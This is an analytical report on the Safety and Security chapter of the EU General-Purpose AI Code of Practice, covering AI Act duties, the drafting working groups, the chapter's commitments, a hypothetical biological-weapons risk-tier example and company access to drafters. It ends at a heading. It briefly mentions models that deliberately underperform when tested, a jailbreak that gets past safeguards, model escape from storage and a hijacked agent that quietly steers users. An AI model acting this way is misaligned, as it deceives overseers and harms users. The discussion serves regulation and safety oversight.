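# The Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: did separate drafting protect the rules on catastrophic risk?

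## The legal duties and the four working groups

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of rules for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. Companies that follow the Code can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it between October 2024 and July 2025. The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, chose the experts and organised the drafting, and it now supervises the companies. On its page about the finished text, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission describes three "separately authored" chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning a model that can perform many different tasks and that other firms can build into their own products. The Safety and Security chapter is only for the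 few providers of the most advanced models.

The safety chapter had its own authors and working groups, within a consultation of about a thousand participants whose concerns ranged from copyright to chemical weapons. Separate drafting might protect rules on catastrophic risk (mass harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large cyber-attacks, or loss of human control over a model), because the people writing them could not weaken them in exchange for concessions on copyright. It might also make little difference if the law had already settled what the rules had to contain. Deciding between these possibilities requires knowing what the law said and who wrote each part of the Code.

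### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. Parliament and the member states took up the subject after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The idea of leaving the details to codes of practice came later, in the closed negotiations over the final text. It probably goes back to a paper of November 2023 in which Italy, France and Germany opposed "un-tested norms" for such models and asked for mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct.

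The Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets two levels of duty. Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose models to document their models, inform the firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models "with systemic risk".

Article 3(65) contains the definition, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act as it now stands, shows unchanged by the amendments of July 2026. It has several elements, and a risk must meet all of them:

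- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which under Article 3(64) are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale across the value chain, which is to say from the model into the products that other firms make with it.

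The definition covers a wide range of harms, and harms to fundamental rights count equally with harms to public security. But a risk must also be *specific* to high-impact capabilities, which narrows the definition because a much weaker model can cause some of the same harms. The later dispute over discrimination centred on how far that word narrows it.

Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risks. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles. They guide interpretation but impose no duties themselves.) In the text on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, the legislators list risks that "international approaches" have identified as needing attention. The list includes all the catastrophic risks: lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent",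 and models that copy themselves or train other models. The same sentence also lists harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation and damage to privacy, and the recital opens by stating that systemic risks are not limited to its examples. Drafters could therefore quote the recital to support either a short list of catastrophic risks or a longer one that included fundamental rights.

### Which models fall under the stricter duties

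What counts as one of "the most advanced" models changes as the technology improves, but a company needs to know before releasing a model whether it meets the definition. Article 51 therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary calculations such as multiplications) in total. The amount of computation is easier to measure than capability, and a company can estimate it before training ends.

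A provider can challenge the presumption. Under Article 52, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that its model will meet it. With the notification, it may argue that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the stricter class. The Commission can also designate a model that no one has notified, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It can change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but the threshold was still 10²⁵ after the amendments of July 2026.

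The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) assumes in its opening pages that there will be only a "small number" of models with systemic risk and of companies providing them, and adds that information from the AI Office seemed to confirm this. The assumption affects how demanding the rules could be, because it is much more reasonable to require detailed reports on each model from a handful of large developers than from hundreds of start-ups.

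### The four duties

Article 55(1) obliges these providers, on top of everything in Article 53, to do four things:

1. Evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm.
2. Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether these arise from the model's development, its release or its use.
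3. Keep track of serious incidents and possible remedies, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.
4. Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

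These are legal obligations and have applied since 2 August 2025 whether or not a company signs anything, though models already on the market at that date got two more years. They are also very general. Article 55 doesn't list the risks, set a level at which a risk becomes unacceptable, or give outside testers a role. A company could read the duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" as requiring months of expert testing on biological weapons, or only a memo.

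The legislators left that gap for a code of practice to fill. Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting of codes, and it must aim for a code that covers at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. Under Article 56(2), the code should identify the "type and nature" of the systemic risks and set out measures and procedures for assessing and managing them, in proportion to their severity and probability. The chairs, as the Code's appointed drafters were called, therefore wrote a list of systemic risks because the Act called for something of the kind. The Act left open which risks went on the list and what a company then had to do about each, and these were settled in the drafting.

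Companies had a reason to cooperate, because the Commission could impose its own common rules by implementing act if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025.

### What a signature brings

Accounts of the Code differ on its legal effect, mostly over the phrase "presumption of conformity". EU product law has long used "harmonised standards", technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one has this presumption, which means the authorities treat it as compliant, as far as the standard covers the duty in question, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

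Following a code of practice does not give providers a presumption of conformity. Under Article 55(2), they "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, but the next sentence reserves the presumption for harmonised standards. Recital 117, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, draws the same distinction. The chairs were careful on this point from the start, stating in the preamble of the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. While drafting was still under way, the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act wrongly stated in *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act* that following the codes would also serve as a presumption of conformity. When the final text came out, the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge told companies in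 *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that signing would not give them the presumption.

Parliament and the member states removed any remaining doubt in July 2026. They wrote in recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

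The same law cleared up a second muddle. The Act refers to an "approved" code, and until 2026 Article 56(6) described two procedures that might count as approval. In one, the AI Office and the AI Board, where the member states sit, assessed whether the code was adequate. In the other, the Commission approved the code by implementing act and gave it "general validity" across the Union. For the Code on general-purpose models the two bodies published their adequacy assessments on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply, and the Commission treated that as enough. The European Union has now deleted the implementing-act route altogether. Providers can rely on a code once the Commission has assessed it as adequate, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. (For this the recital cites Articles 53(4) and 54(2). The latter is about authorised representatives and looks like a slip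 for 55(2), where the rule for models with systemic risk actually is.)

Signatories get a recognised way to show compliance, which the Commission still judges case by case, and a lighter style of supervision. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and they benefit from increased trust. When it sets a fine, the Commission can count commitments under the Code in a company's favour. A company that does not sign has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" and can expect more requests for information. The benefits of signing apply chapter by chapter, so a company that opts out of one chapter loses them for the duties which that chapter covers.

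The Code adds no obligations to the Act, but in practice it supplies most of the detail needed to judge whether a company has met its obligations on catastrophic risk. A weak duty in the Code would leave Article 55 in force but make it much harder to apply.

### From call to publication

Article 56(9) required a finished code by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act took effect. On 30 July 2024, just before the Act took effect, the AI Office invited applications to take part and opened a public consultation, which closed on 18 September. The plenary held its first meeting online on 30 September, and the chairs began work in October.

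The first draft, of 36 pages, appeared on 14 November 2024, and the second, of 66 pages, on 19 December. The third followed on 11 March 2025, with written comments due by the end of that month. Participants could comment on each draft, and the working groups met to discuss it. The companies that would have to follow the rules also had separate workshops with the chairs. The chairs described the third draft as the basis for the "final drafting round". The 2 May deadline passed without a code, and the final version appeared on 10 July 2025, almost ten weeks late and a little over three weeks before the duties took effect. No draft was made public between March and July, so the changes made in that interval, some of them important, are visible only by comparing the third draft with the final text.

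### Three of the four groups wrote the systemic-risk rules

The AI Office divided the plenary into four working groups, each with a chair or two co-chairs, plus two vice-chairs. Three of the groups worked mainly on the safety rules and the fourth mainly on other subjects, although the safety rules are often described as the work of a single group.

| Working group | Subject | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
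|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| 2 | Identifying and assessing systemic risk | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3 | Technical mitigation of systemic risk | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4 | Governance of systemic risk | Marietje Schaake | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

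Nine of the thirteen experts therefore worked on systemic risk. The best known were Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has warned for some years about loss of control, and Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Most of the thirteen came from computer science or the study of AI governance, and the only lawyers were the ones handling copyright. The AI Office did not pay the experts. Most had posts outside the EU, at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada or at a think tank.

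The measures were weighted the same way. Of the 22 in the European Commission's first draft, five dealt with transparency and copyright and seventeen with systemic risk. The seventeen follow the boundaries between the groups fairly closely. One sets out a taxonomy of risks, one covers each company's overall safety framework, four cover risk assessment, three cover technical mitigation, and eight cover governance, including independent expert assessment, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. By March 2025, the draft had two commitments for all providers and sixteen only for those with systemic-risk models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The final Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments.

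Splitting one article of the Act among three groups made it harder to keep the rules consistent, especially under time pressure. Risk assessment is of little use unless its results trigger some mitigation, and someone inside the company has to be responsible for both. The AI Office had planned to appoint one chair to coordinate the drafts of all the groups, but it never did. Over the months the three systemic-risk groups still came to work more closely, and their text became a single chapter. Group 1 split, because transparency and copyright had different chairs and produced texts in quite different styles, and each became its own chapter. The four groups thus produced three chapters, which don't match the division in the original plan.

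### How many people took part

Published figures range from "nearly 1,000" to "over 1,400" participants, mainly because the Commission counted different things. The European Commission's page during the drafting, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the nearly 1,000 participants in the September plenary as the eligible respondents to the July call, "including a high number of professional organisations". This figure therefore counts accepted applications. Some came from individual academics and others from bodies with many members, so it overstates the number of organisations and doesn't show how many people they represented. In March 2025 the Commission wrote of "around 1000 stakeholders" and included representatives of member states and observers. At publication it gave the total as over 1,400, again including the member states.

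The number of written submissions is a better guide to how many participants did any work. The chairs counted 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 to the survey on the first draft and 336 to the survey on the second, according to the European Commission's third draft. Each survey drew roughly one response for every three participants, which is respectable for a technical document with a deadline of about two weeks in the first round. The three counts add up to 1,117. The Commission's final total is over 1,600 written submissions, which leaves close to 500 for comments on the third draft and anything else the total included.

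These numbers don't measure influence, because the plenary did not vote and the chairs did not need consensus. The chairs could adopt a rule that most participants opposed, and sometimes they did. An unpopular safety rule might therefore survive because the chairs were independent and did not have to bargain, whether or not separate drafting also protected it.

### What was separate and what was shared

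The systemic-risk rules had their own chairs from the start. Only providers above the Article 51 threshold had to follow the rules. The opening consultation also covered risk in a separate section from transparency and copyright.

The first two drafts were single texts with sections for the different subjects. In March 2025 the Commission first published Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security as separate documents, but a fourth document still held a common preamble, common objectives and all eighteen commitments. The chapters became fully separate only in the final version. A separate chapter therefore cannot explain any rise or fall in a risk's prominence in the drafts between November and March, though separate working groups could.

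Throughout the drafting, the four groups shared one plenary and one set of drafting principles, including proportionality to risk and lighter treatment of small companies. All thirteen chairs and vice-chairs signed the opening statements of the first and third drafts, which describe four groups "working in close collaboration". For all four groups, the AI Office wrote the consultation questions, ran the meetings, gave the chairs legal advice and published the drafts. In the second draft it also inserted a box of its own, suggesting that text on what counts as a systemic risk might belong in official guidelines instead of the Code. The separate track kept the safety chairs out of the copyright negotiations, but they still dealt with the Commission and the companies.

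It is hard to credit separate drafting with protecting these rules, because Article 55 had already set the duties apart before any group met. It placed extra duties only on providers of the most advanced models, covering evaluation, risk mitigation, incidents and security. If a single committee had written the entire Code, it would still have needed a part on systemic risk that applied only to those providers. The AI Office's decision to give that part three groups and nine experts may have made it longer or stricter. Direct testimony on this will be scarce for years, because the chairs signed confidentiality declarations that bar them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval.

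The published texts are open to anyone, however, and they allow four tests of whether a rule on catastrophic risk survived.

*Is the risk still listed?* A risk counts as listed if every signatory of the chapter must assess it. A risk that appears only as an example, or in an appendix of things to consider, does not count, even if the text describes it at length.

The Code is voluntary, so I count a duty as binding if a company that has signed the chapter must perform it and cannot decide for itself that the duty does not apply. Wording that only encourages a company to act does not meet this test. Exceptions need a closer look because a broad one can cancel the rule, though a narrow one may be harmless.

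The AI Office can verify whether a developer kept a promise to run a particular kind of test before release and hand over the results, but it can't verify a promise to take risk seriously. Whether someone outside the company takes part in the checking also matters a good deal, because otherwise the developer assesses its own compliance.

*Is the duty enforced?* The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Before then, a rule could pass the other three tests and still depend on voluntary compliance by the companies that had signed the code.

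## What the chapter requires before a model is released

The final chapter breaks the general duties of Article 55 into ten commitments, each with more detailed "measures" beneath it. A company that signs has to work through most of them before its model reaches the EU market, and repeat much of the work while the model stays there. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) arranges the commitments in roughly the order in which a provider meets them.

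| No. | What the signatory must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopt a Framework, its standing document on assessing and reducing systemic risks | At least two weeks before release |
| 2 | Identify the model's systemic risks | Before release, and again after material changes |
| 3 | Analyse each of those risks | As above, with monitoring after release |
| 4 | Decide whether the risks are acceptable | Before going ahead with development, release or use |
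| 5 | Apply safety measures | Throughout the model's life |
| 6 | Protect the model against theft and unauthorised access | Until it publishes or securely deletes the model's parameters |
| 7 | Give the AI Office a Model Report | By release, with regular updates |
| 8 | Assign responsibility for systemic risk inside the company | Continuously |
| 9 | Report serious incidents | Within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
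| 10 | Keep records and, where necessary, publish summaries | Model documentation for at least ten years |

### From the Framework to the release decision

The first requirement is the Framework. Besides meeting the two-week limit, the company must finish it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model. Notification is often due during training, so a company may have to settle its Framework before it has full test results. Several developers already had such documents. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, listed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in a comparison with the chapter.

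A signatory describes in its Framework how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable and which safeguards it will add as the risk grows. It estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached so far. It also has to disclose whether governments or other outsiders influence its release decisions. The signatory sends the unredacted Framework to the AI Office within five business days of giving it final approval.

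The company then identifies the model's risks in two ways, both set out in Measure 2.1. First, it compiles its own list of possible risks, drawing on examples that range from major accidents and loss of privacy to concentration of power, and decides which risks on the list meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. Second, it includes four specified risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation.

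For each risk from either route, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, gathers outside information, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a real attacker would, and they must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms when it detects a test. Outside evaluators must normally run tests too. The final estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate". Even a rating was a step forward. Companies typically measured only what a model could do and compared the result with a capability threshold, according to Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the drafts, in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

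The company uses all this work to decide, under Commitment 4, whether the model's risks are acceptable. Measure 4.1 normally requires it to define measurable tiers for each risk, based on model capabilities and, if it chooses, other metrics. At least one tier must lie above the level the model has reached, so the company always has a further limit to watch for. The company must also justify why its method ensures that each risk, and the model's overall risk, is acceptable.

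The company must include a safety margin when it applies the tiers. The margin has to allow for the possibility that tests may miss abilities users later discover, that the model could improve after the assessment through better tools or further training, and that attackers might get around the safeguards. The chapter doesn't specify how large the margin must be.

Under Measure 4.2, the company may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. It then adds safeguards, identifies and analyses the risks again, and decides whether they are now acceptable.

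### Safeguards, reports and responsibility

The chapter is much more specific about protecting a model from theft than about preventing it from causing harm. For safety, Commitment 5 requires measures that are "appropriate" and robust enough to withstand deliberate attack. The chairs' examples include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests and limiting early access to vetted users, but a company doesn't have to use any particular one.

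Commitment 6 requires the company to plan, at a minimum, for threats from insiders and from an outside group of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. An appendix lists controls such as encryption, multi-factor authentication and background checks, and a company that departs from one must achieve the same objective another way. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download.

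In the Model Report, the company gives the AI Office a detailed justification for releasing the model and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report also includes the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can interpret the results themselves. It can arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and has received a shorter interim version. For its most capable models, the company must generally send an update at least every six months. The company doesn't have to wait for the AI Office's approval at any stage.

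The public sees much less. Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, so Papadatos's statement that they "must publish" these summaries is too strong. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) criticised the condition for limiting public scrutiny.

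Commitment 8 requires a company to make someone responsible for managing each risk and someone responsible for monitoring how it is managed, with a board or similar body overseeing both. A large company can, for example, satisfy the measure by giving the monitoring to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. Staff with these responsibilities must have enough money, people, information and computing power for the job.

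After release, Commitment 9 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. These run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape from secure storage | 5 days |
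| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

An exception applies in "exceptional circumstances". If the incident continues, the company updates its report at least every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### A biological-weapons risk, step by step

The provider, its model and all the test scores in this example are hypothetical. The descriptions of the second and third tiers and most of the second tier's safeguards are adapted from *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by METR, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The provider measures the biological-weapons risk by the share of difficult laboratory-planning problems that a model solves.

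| Tier | What the model can do | Starts at | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saves trained biologists time but gives novices little help | 20% | Refusal training and monitoring of use |
| 2 | Significantly raises a non-expert's chance of making a weapon that could kill over 100 people | 50% | Identity checks for advanced biology requests, input and output filters, long adversarial testing, strong protection against theft |
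| 3 | Lifts experts to roughly the level of a leading state weapons programme | 80% | No release outside the company |

The provider's new model solves 62% of the problems. The provider has chosen a safety margin of ten percentage points, so it treats the score as 72%, and the model stays in the second tier. If the model had solved 71%, the margin would have put it in the third tier, and the provider could not have released it under its own Framework.

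A model that reaches the second tier can still be released if the company puts the promised safeguards in place, tests them under attack and judges the remaining risk acceptable. Suppose its testers find a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards, that works on most dangerous questions. The company can't judge the risk acceptable, so Measure 4.2 bars the planned release. The company then strengthens the filters and repeats the process. Once the jailbreak no longer works and a further search finds no replacement, the company can judge the risk acceptable and put the model on the market. It explains all this in the Model Report. If someone publishes a new jailbreak a month later that undermines the justification, the company must update the report and run the full assessment again.

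The provider also has to update the forecast in its Framework. Its earlier models had reached only the first tier, so it forecast when it would reach the second. It now has to estimate when it will reach the third. If it had defined only two tiers, it would have to add another, because the new model would already have reached the highest one. This was already a practical problem in August 2025. METR recorded that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had taken precautions because their models might have reached a level like the second tier here, and it advised companies in that position to add a higher tier.

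Because biological weapons are on the list, the company had to assess them and use tiers, but it chose the numbers itself. If it had started the second tier at 75%, the same model would have been in the first tier and could have been released with only refusal training and monitoring. The AI Office could object that such a tier was not "appropriate", but it would have to argue the point, because the chapter sets no figure. A provider can also narrow a listed risk through its definitions. METR's tier leaves out radiological weapons, on the ground that they would probably kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons, because a model can't supply the material, although both are part of the listed risk.

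### A privacy risk takes the other route

Now suppose the same hypothetical provider offers the model as a personal assistant with access to a user's email, bank account and medical records. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision), describes an assistant that books a medical appointment. It may need to give the clinic the patient's medical history, but it should not pass on financial details. An assistant that failed to keep such information separate could make the same mistake for millions of people.

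Privacy is one of the examples the company must draw on in its open search, so the risk goes on the initial list. To go further, it has to meet every part of the Act's definition of systemic risk. A popular assistant could plausibly have a significant impact on the EU market and spread the risk at scale. It is harder to show that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. As Gardhouse and colleagues recount, the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda revealed users' names and home addresses in 2021, long before today's most advanced models. Under the text, the company could defensibly argue either that careless handling of personal data is an old fault of language models and therefore not specific to advanced ones, or that combining data from many sources over a long task is a new ability with new dangers.

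If the company decides that the risk is not systemic, the chapter requires no scenarios, tests or acceptance decision for it. The company still has to describe its search for systemic risks in the Model Report, so the AI Office can question the result. If the assistant later causes a serious breach of data-protection law, the company may have to report it within 15 days and consider it in its next search.

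If the company decides that the risk is systemic, it must analyse the risk as thoroughly as a listed one, and the same release rule applies. But Measure 4.1 lets the company use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. For example, it might set a limit on how often the model passes on information that it should have kept private, a criterion based more on a tendency than a capability. Without tiers, the company would also not have to describe the safeguards for each tier in the Framework or forecast when it will reach the next one.

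Once a risk is listed, a company therefore can't leave it out and has somewhat less freedom to choose how to measure it. Companies had been leaving some of these risks out of their frameworks. In July 2025, Papadatos found that no company's framework dealt comprehensively with all four listed risks. Anthropic's did not cover manipulation, and Meta's did not cover loss of control.

### How much the provider decides

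Even for a listed risk, the provider chooses the tiers, the tests, the size of the safety margin, the safeguards and the level of risk it will accept. The chapter limits these choices mainly through two standards. Measures must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. Many must also be at least "state of the art", meaning ahead of accepted best practice. The provider has to justify its choices, and the AI Office can reject the justification.

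The main argument for this freedom is that nobody knew enough in 2025 to write better rules. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), a brief for the think tank interface, describes how regulators usually struggle with fast-moving technology, because specific rules go out of date before they apply and vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. The brief considers the chapter a reasonable response to this problem. The chapter is more prescriptive than earlier voluntary commitments about which documents a company must write and when, but it doesn't prescribe which safety measures to use. The METR template supports the brief's point about specific rules. It identifies its biological tier by comparison with named models of mid-2025, so if the Code had included the same benchmark, regulators would have needed to revise it as soon as newer models surpassed the named ones.

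Risk tiers can also constrain a company that writes its own. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argued after a meeting on the subject that defining an unacceptable level "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept" and provides clear triggers for stronger precautions. According to CSET, acceptable levels of risk had been "almost universally undefined" at the leading companies, which left them free to decide at the moment of release, when commercial pressure is greatest. CSET concluded that setting criteria in advance prevents a company from adjusting its tolerance just before a release.

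Measure 1.3 allows a company to update its Framework and sets no waiting period before a changed tier takes effect. A company could therefore raise the threshold after a disappointing test result, provided that it could still defend the Framework as state of the art. It would have to record what it changed and why, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days.

Critics see the provider's freedom as the chapter's central weakness. *GPAI Code of Practice*, an analysis by the Dutch responsible-AI organisation ALLAI, objects that the tiers introduce a category of "acceptable" systemic risk that is not in the Act, and that letting the provider decide what belongs in it creates a "dangerous sliding scale". It also points out that no one has to approve a model before release. The objection to the category is weaker than the objection to who decides, because a duty to mitigate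 risks doesn't require eliminating them, so someone has to decide how much may remain. But the company that decides also profits from the release, and two companies could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models without either breaking the rules.

Other industries have solved this with a common limit. Papadatos cites the US Federal Aviation Administration, which allows fewer than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours, and argues that AI regulation should eventually have explicit limits too. He accepts that regulators cannot yet set them for every risk. Aviation authorities base their figure on decades of accident records, while estimates of how a model changes the chance of a biological attack rest on proxy tests and expert judgement.

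The chapter could become stricter as that evidence improves. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, and emergency updates in very rare cases. The European Commission has since said that the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and may issue guidance in between. But signatories must sign again for an updated text to bind them, and they can withdraw at any time. The risk of losing signatories therefore limits how far the Commission can use the Code to restrict providers' choices, although Article 55 would still apply to a company that left.

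### AI agents

Gardhouse and colleagues examined how well these rules fit agents and were fairly positive about the assessment stage. Open-ended tests, scenarios and repeated assessment can reveal behaviour that single questions would miss. The company must also test its model with the kind of tools and software users are likely to connect to it. Loss of control is a listed risk, so every signatory must consider whether people could still direct or shut down the model.

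They found the safeguards weaker. Filters and refusals work best when one request is plainly dangerous, but an agent can do harm through a long series of steps that each look harmless. In their example, an attacker hijacks an agent that gives financial or health advice. The agent continues to give useful advice while gradually steering the user's decisions by what it emphasises and omits. A filter that checks each message separately would probably miss this. They also note that the chapter offers little concrete guidance on supervising agents and does not discuss measures such as model-level emergency stops.

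These gaps arise because the chapter lets providers choose their own safeguards. It doesn't prescribe specific safeguards against biological weapons either, but there companies can draw on established methods and their competitors' practice, and the AI Office can use both to judge whether a measure is "appropriate". Agents that work unsupervised for hours offer much less practice to compare with, so the AI Office has less to enforce in the area where loss of control is most likely to arise.

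Incident reporting has a related problem. When an agent causes harm, the fault may lie in the model, a tool it used, the settings another company chose, or some combination of these, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that no single company may have all the information needed to find the cause. The low threshold for reporting helps, because a provider must report once it reasonably suspects that its model was involved, even indirectly. But the provider first has to learn of the harm, and the businesses that built and ran the agent may have much of the evidence.

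## Who could reach the drafters: open meetings and company workshops

The chapter lets providers set their own risk tiers and choose their own safeguards. Providers also had closer contact with the drafters than anyone else in the consultation, and critics of the Code suspect that providers used that contact to weaken the rules. Testing that suspicion requires knowing what each kind of participant could do to change the text, and whether companies could reach the three safety groups as easily as the copyright group.

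| Channel | Who could use it | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Opening consultation | Anyone | Written answers before a draft existed |
| Survey on each draft | All plenary participants | Written comments, usually within two weeks |
| Working-group meetings | Members of the group | Polls, votes on questions, a few short speeches |
| Provider workshops | Companies that develop models | Direct discussion with the chairs in every drafting round |
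| Civil society workshop | Civil society organisations | One discussion, after the third draft |
| AI Board and Parliament meetings | Member states and MEPs | Discussion with the chairs |
| Private meetings | Anyone who could arrange one | Discussion with a chair or with Commission officials |

### Written comments and online meetings

Most participants relied on written comments. Industry also disliked the pace. The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology-policy blog, complained that participants had only ten days to respond to the first draft, though they had ten working days.

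Each working group met online three times to discuss the drafts. According to MediaLaws' legal commentary *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, each group had about 300 members, and ten people, all chosen in advance, spoke at each meeting. That makes roughly thirty speaking slots per group. The European Commission wrote that participants could give "verbal feedback" at these meetings, but most had no chance to speak.

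*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation published in April 2025 by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, gives a fuller description from people who attended. Participants submitted questions beforehand through Slido, an online tool, and voted for the ones they liked. The AI Office normally took the top ten, though some sources said it occasionally avoided controversial ones. During the meeting, participants could not unmute themselves or write in a chat, so they could only react with emojis. Applications for a speaking slot sometimes closed before the document under discussion had arrived.

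It was also hard to find allies. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards. Many civil society organisations had one or two people to follow the entire process.

These organisations had long asked for a workshop of their own. They got one after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 said the organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible. (MediaLaws states that civil society never had a workshop. This seems to be a mistake, since the European Commission had also announced in March 2025 that the chairs planned to invite these organisations to one.) By then Reporters Without Borders had left the process. Others stayed because they feared the text would become weaker without them.

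### The provider workshops

The Act gives providers and civil society different roles. Under Article 56(3), the AI Office may invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while civil society, academics and other firms "may support the process". The AI Office at first leaned towards drafting in private but opened the process after public and political pressure, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a CSIS analysis by Laura Caroli, a former European Parliament adviser. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the result "could be seen as a compromise". Civil society took part, although the Act did not require it, and providers had direct access.

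CCIA, a technology trade association, had asked for something similar in *The AIA Code of Practice* (2024), published that September. It wanted each group's level of participation in the drafting to reflect providers' different responsibilities, and it wanted predictable rounds of exchanges between providers and the AI Office. The Commission announced the first workshop in October, though it may have been planning one anyway.

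That workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the chairs would lead the discussion with questions, some of them based on the companies' consultation responses. The programme had one part on transparency and copyright and another on systemic risk, with working groups 2, 3 and 4. The safety chairs therefore met the companies within weeks of starting work. Separate drafting did not prevent this contact, and may even have helped the companies by giving them a session on the safety rules alone.

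The European Commission's timetable included four rounds of provider workshops by the end of March 2025. The January and March workshops were scheduled a week after the working-group meetings. Providers also belonged to the working groups, so they could hear other participants' objections before meeting the chairs. In January, their meeting with the chairs also came after the deadline for everyone's written comments.

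Corporate Europe Observatory obtained a reported list of the invited organisations. Fifteen of those listed, nearly half, were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. European developers such as Mistral AI were also listed. The list had about thirty organisations, many more than the "small number" of companies that the chairs expected to have systemic-risk models, so some companies that could discuss the safety rules would probably never have to follow them.

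### Google's complaint, and the case for the workshops

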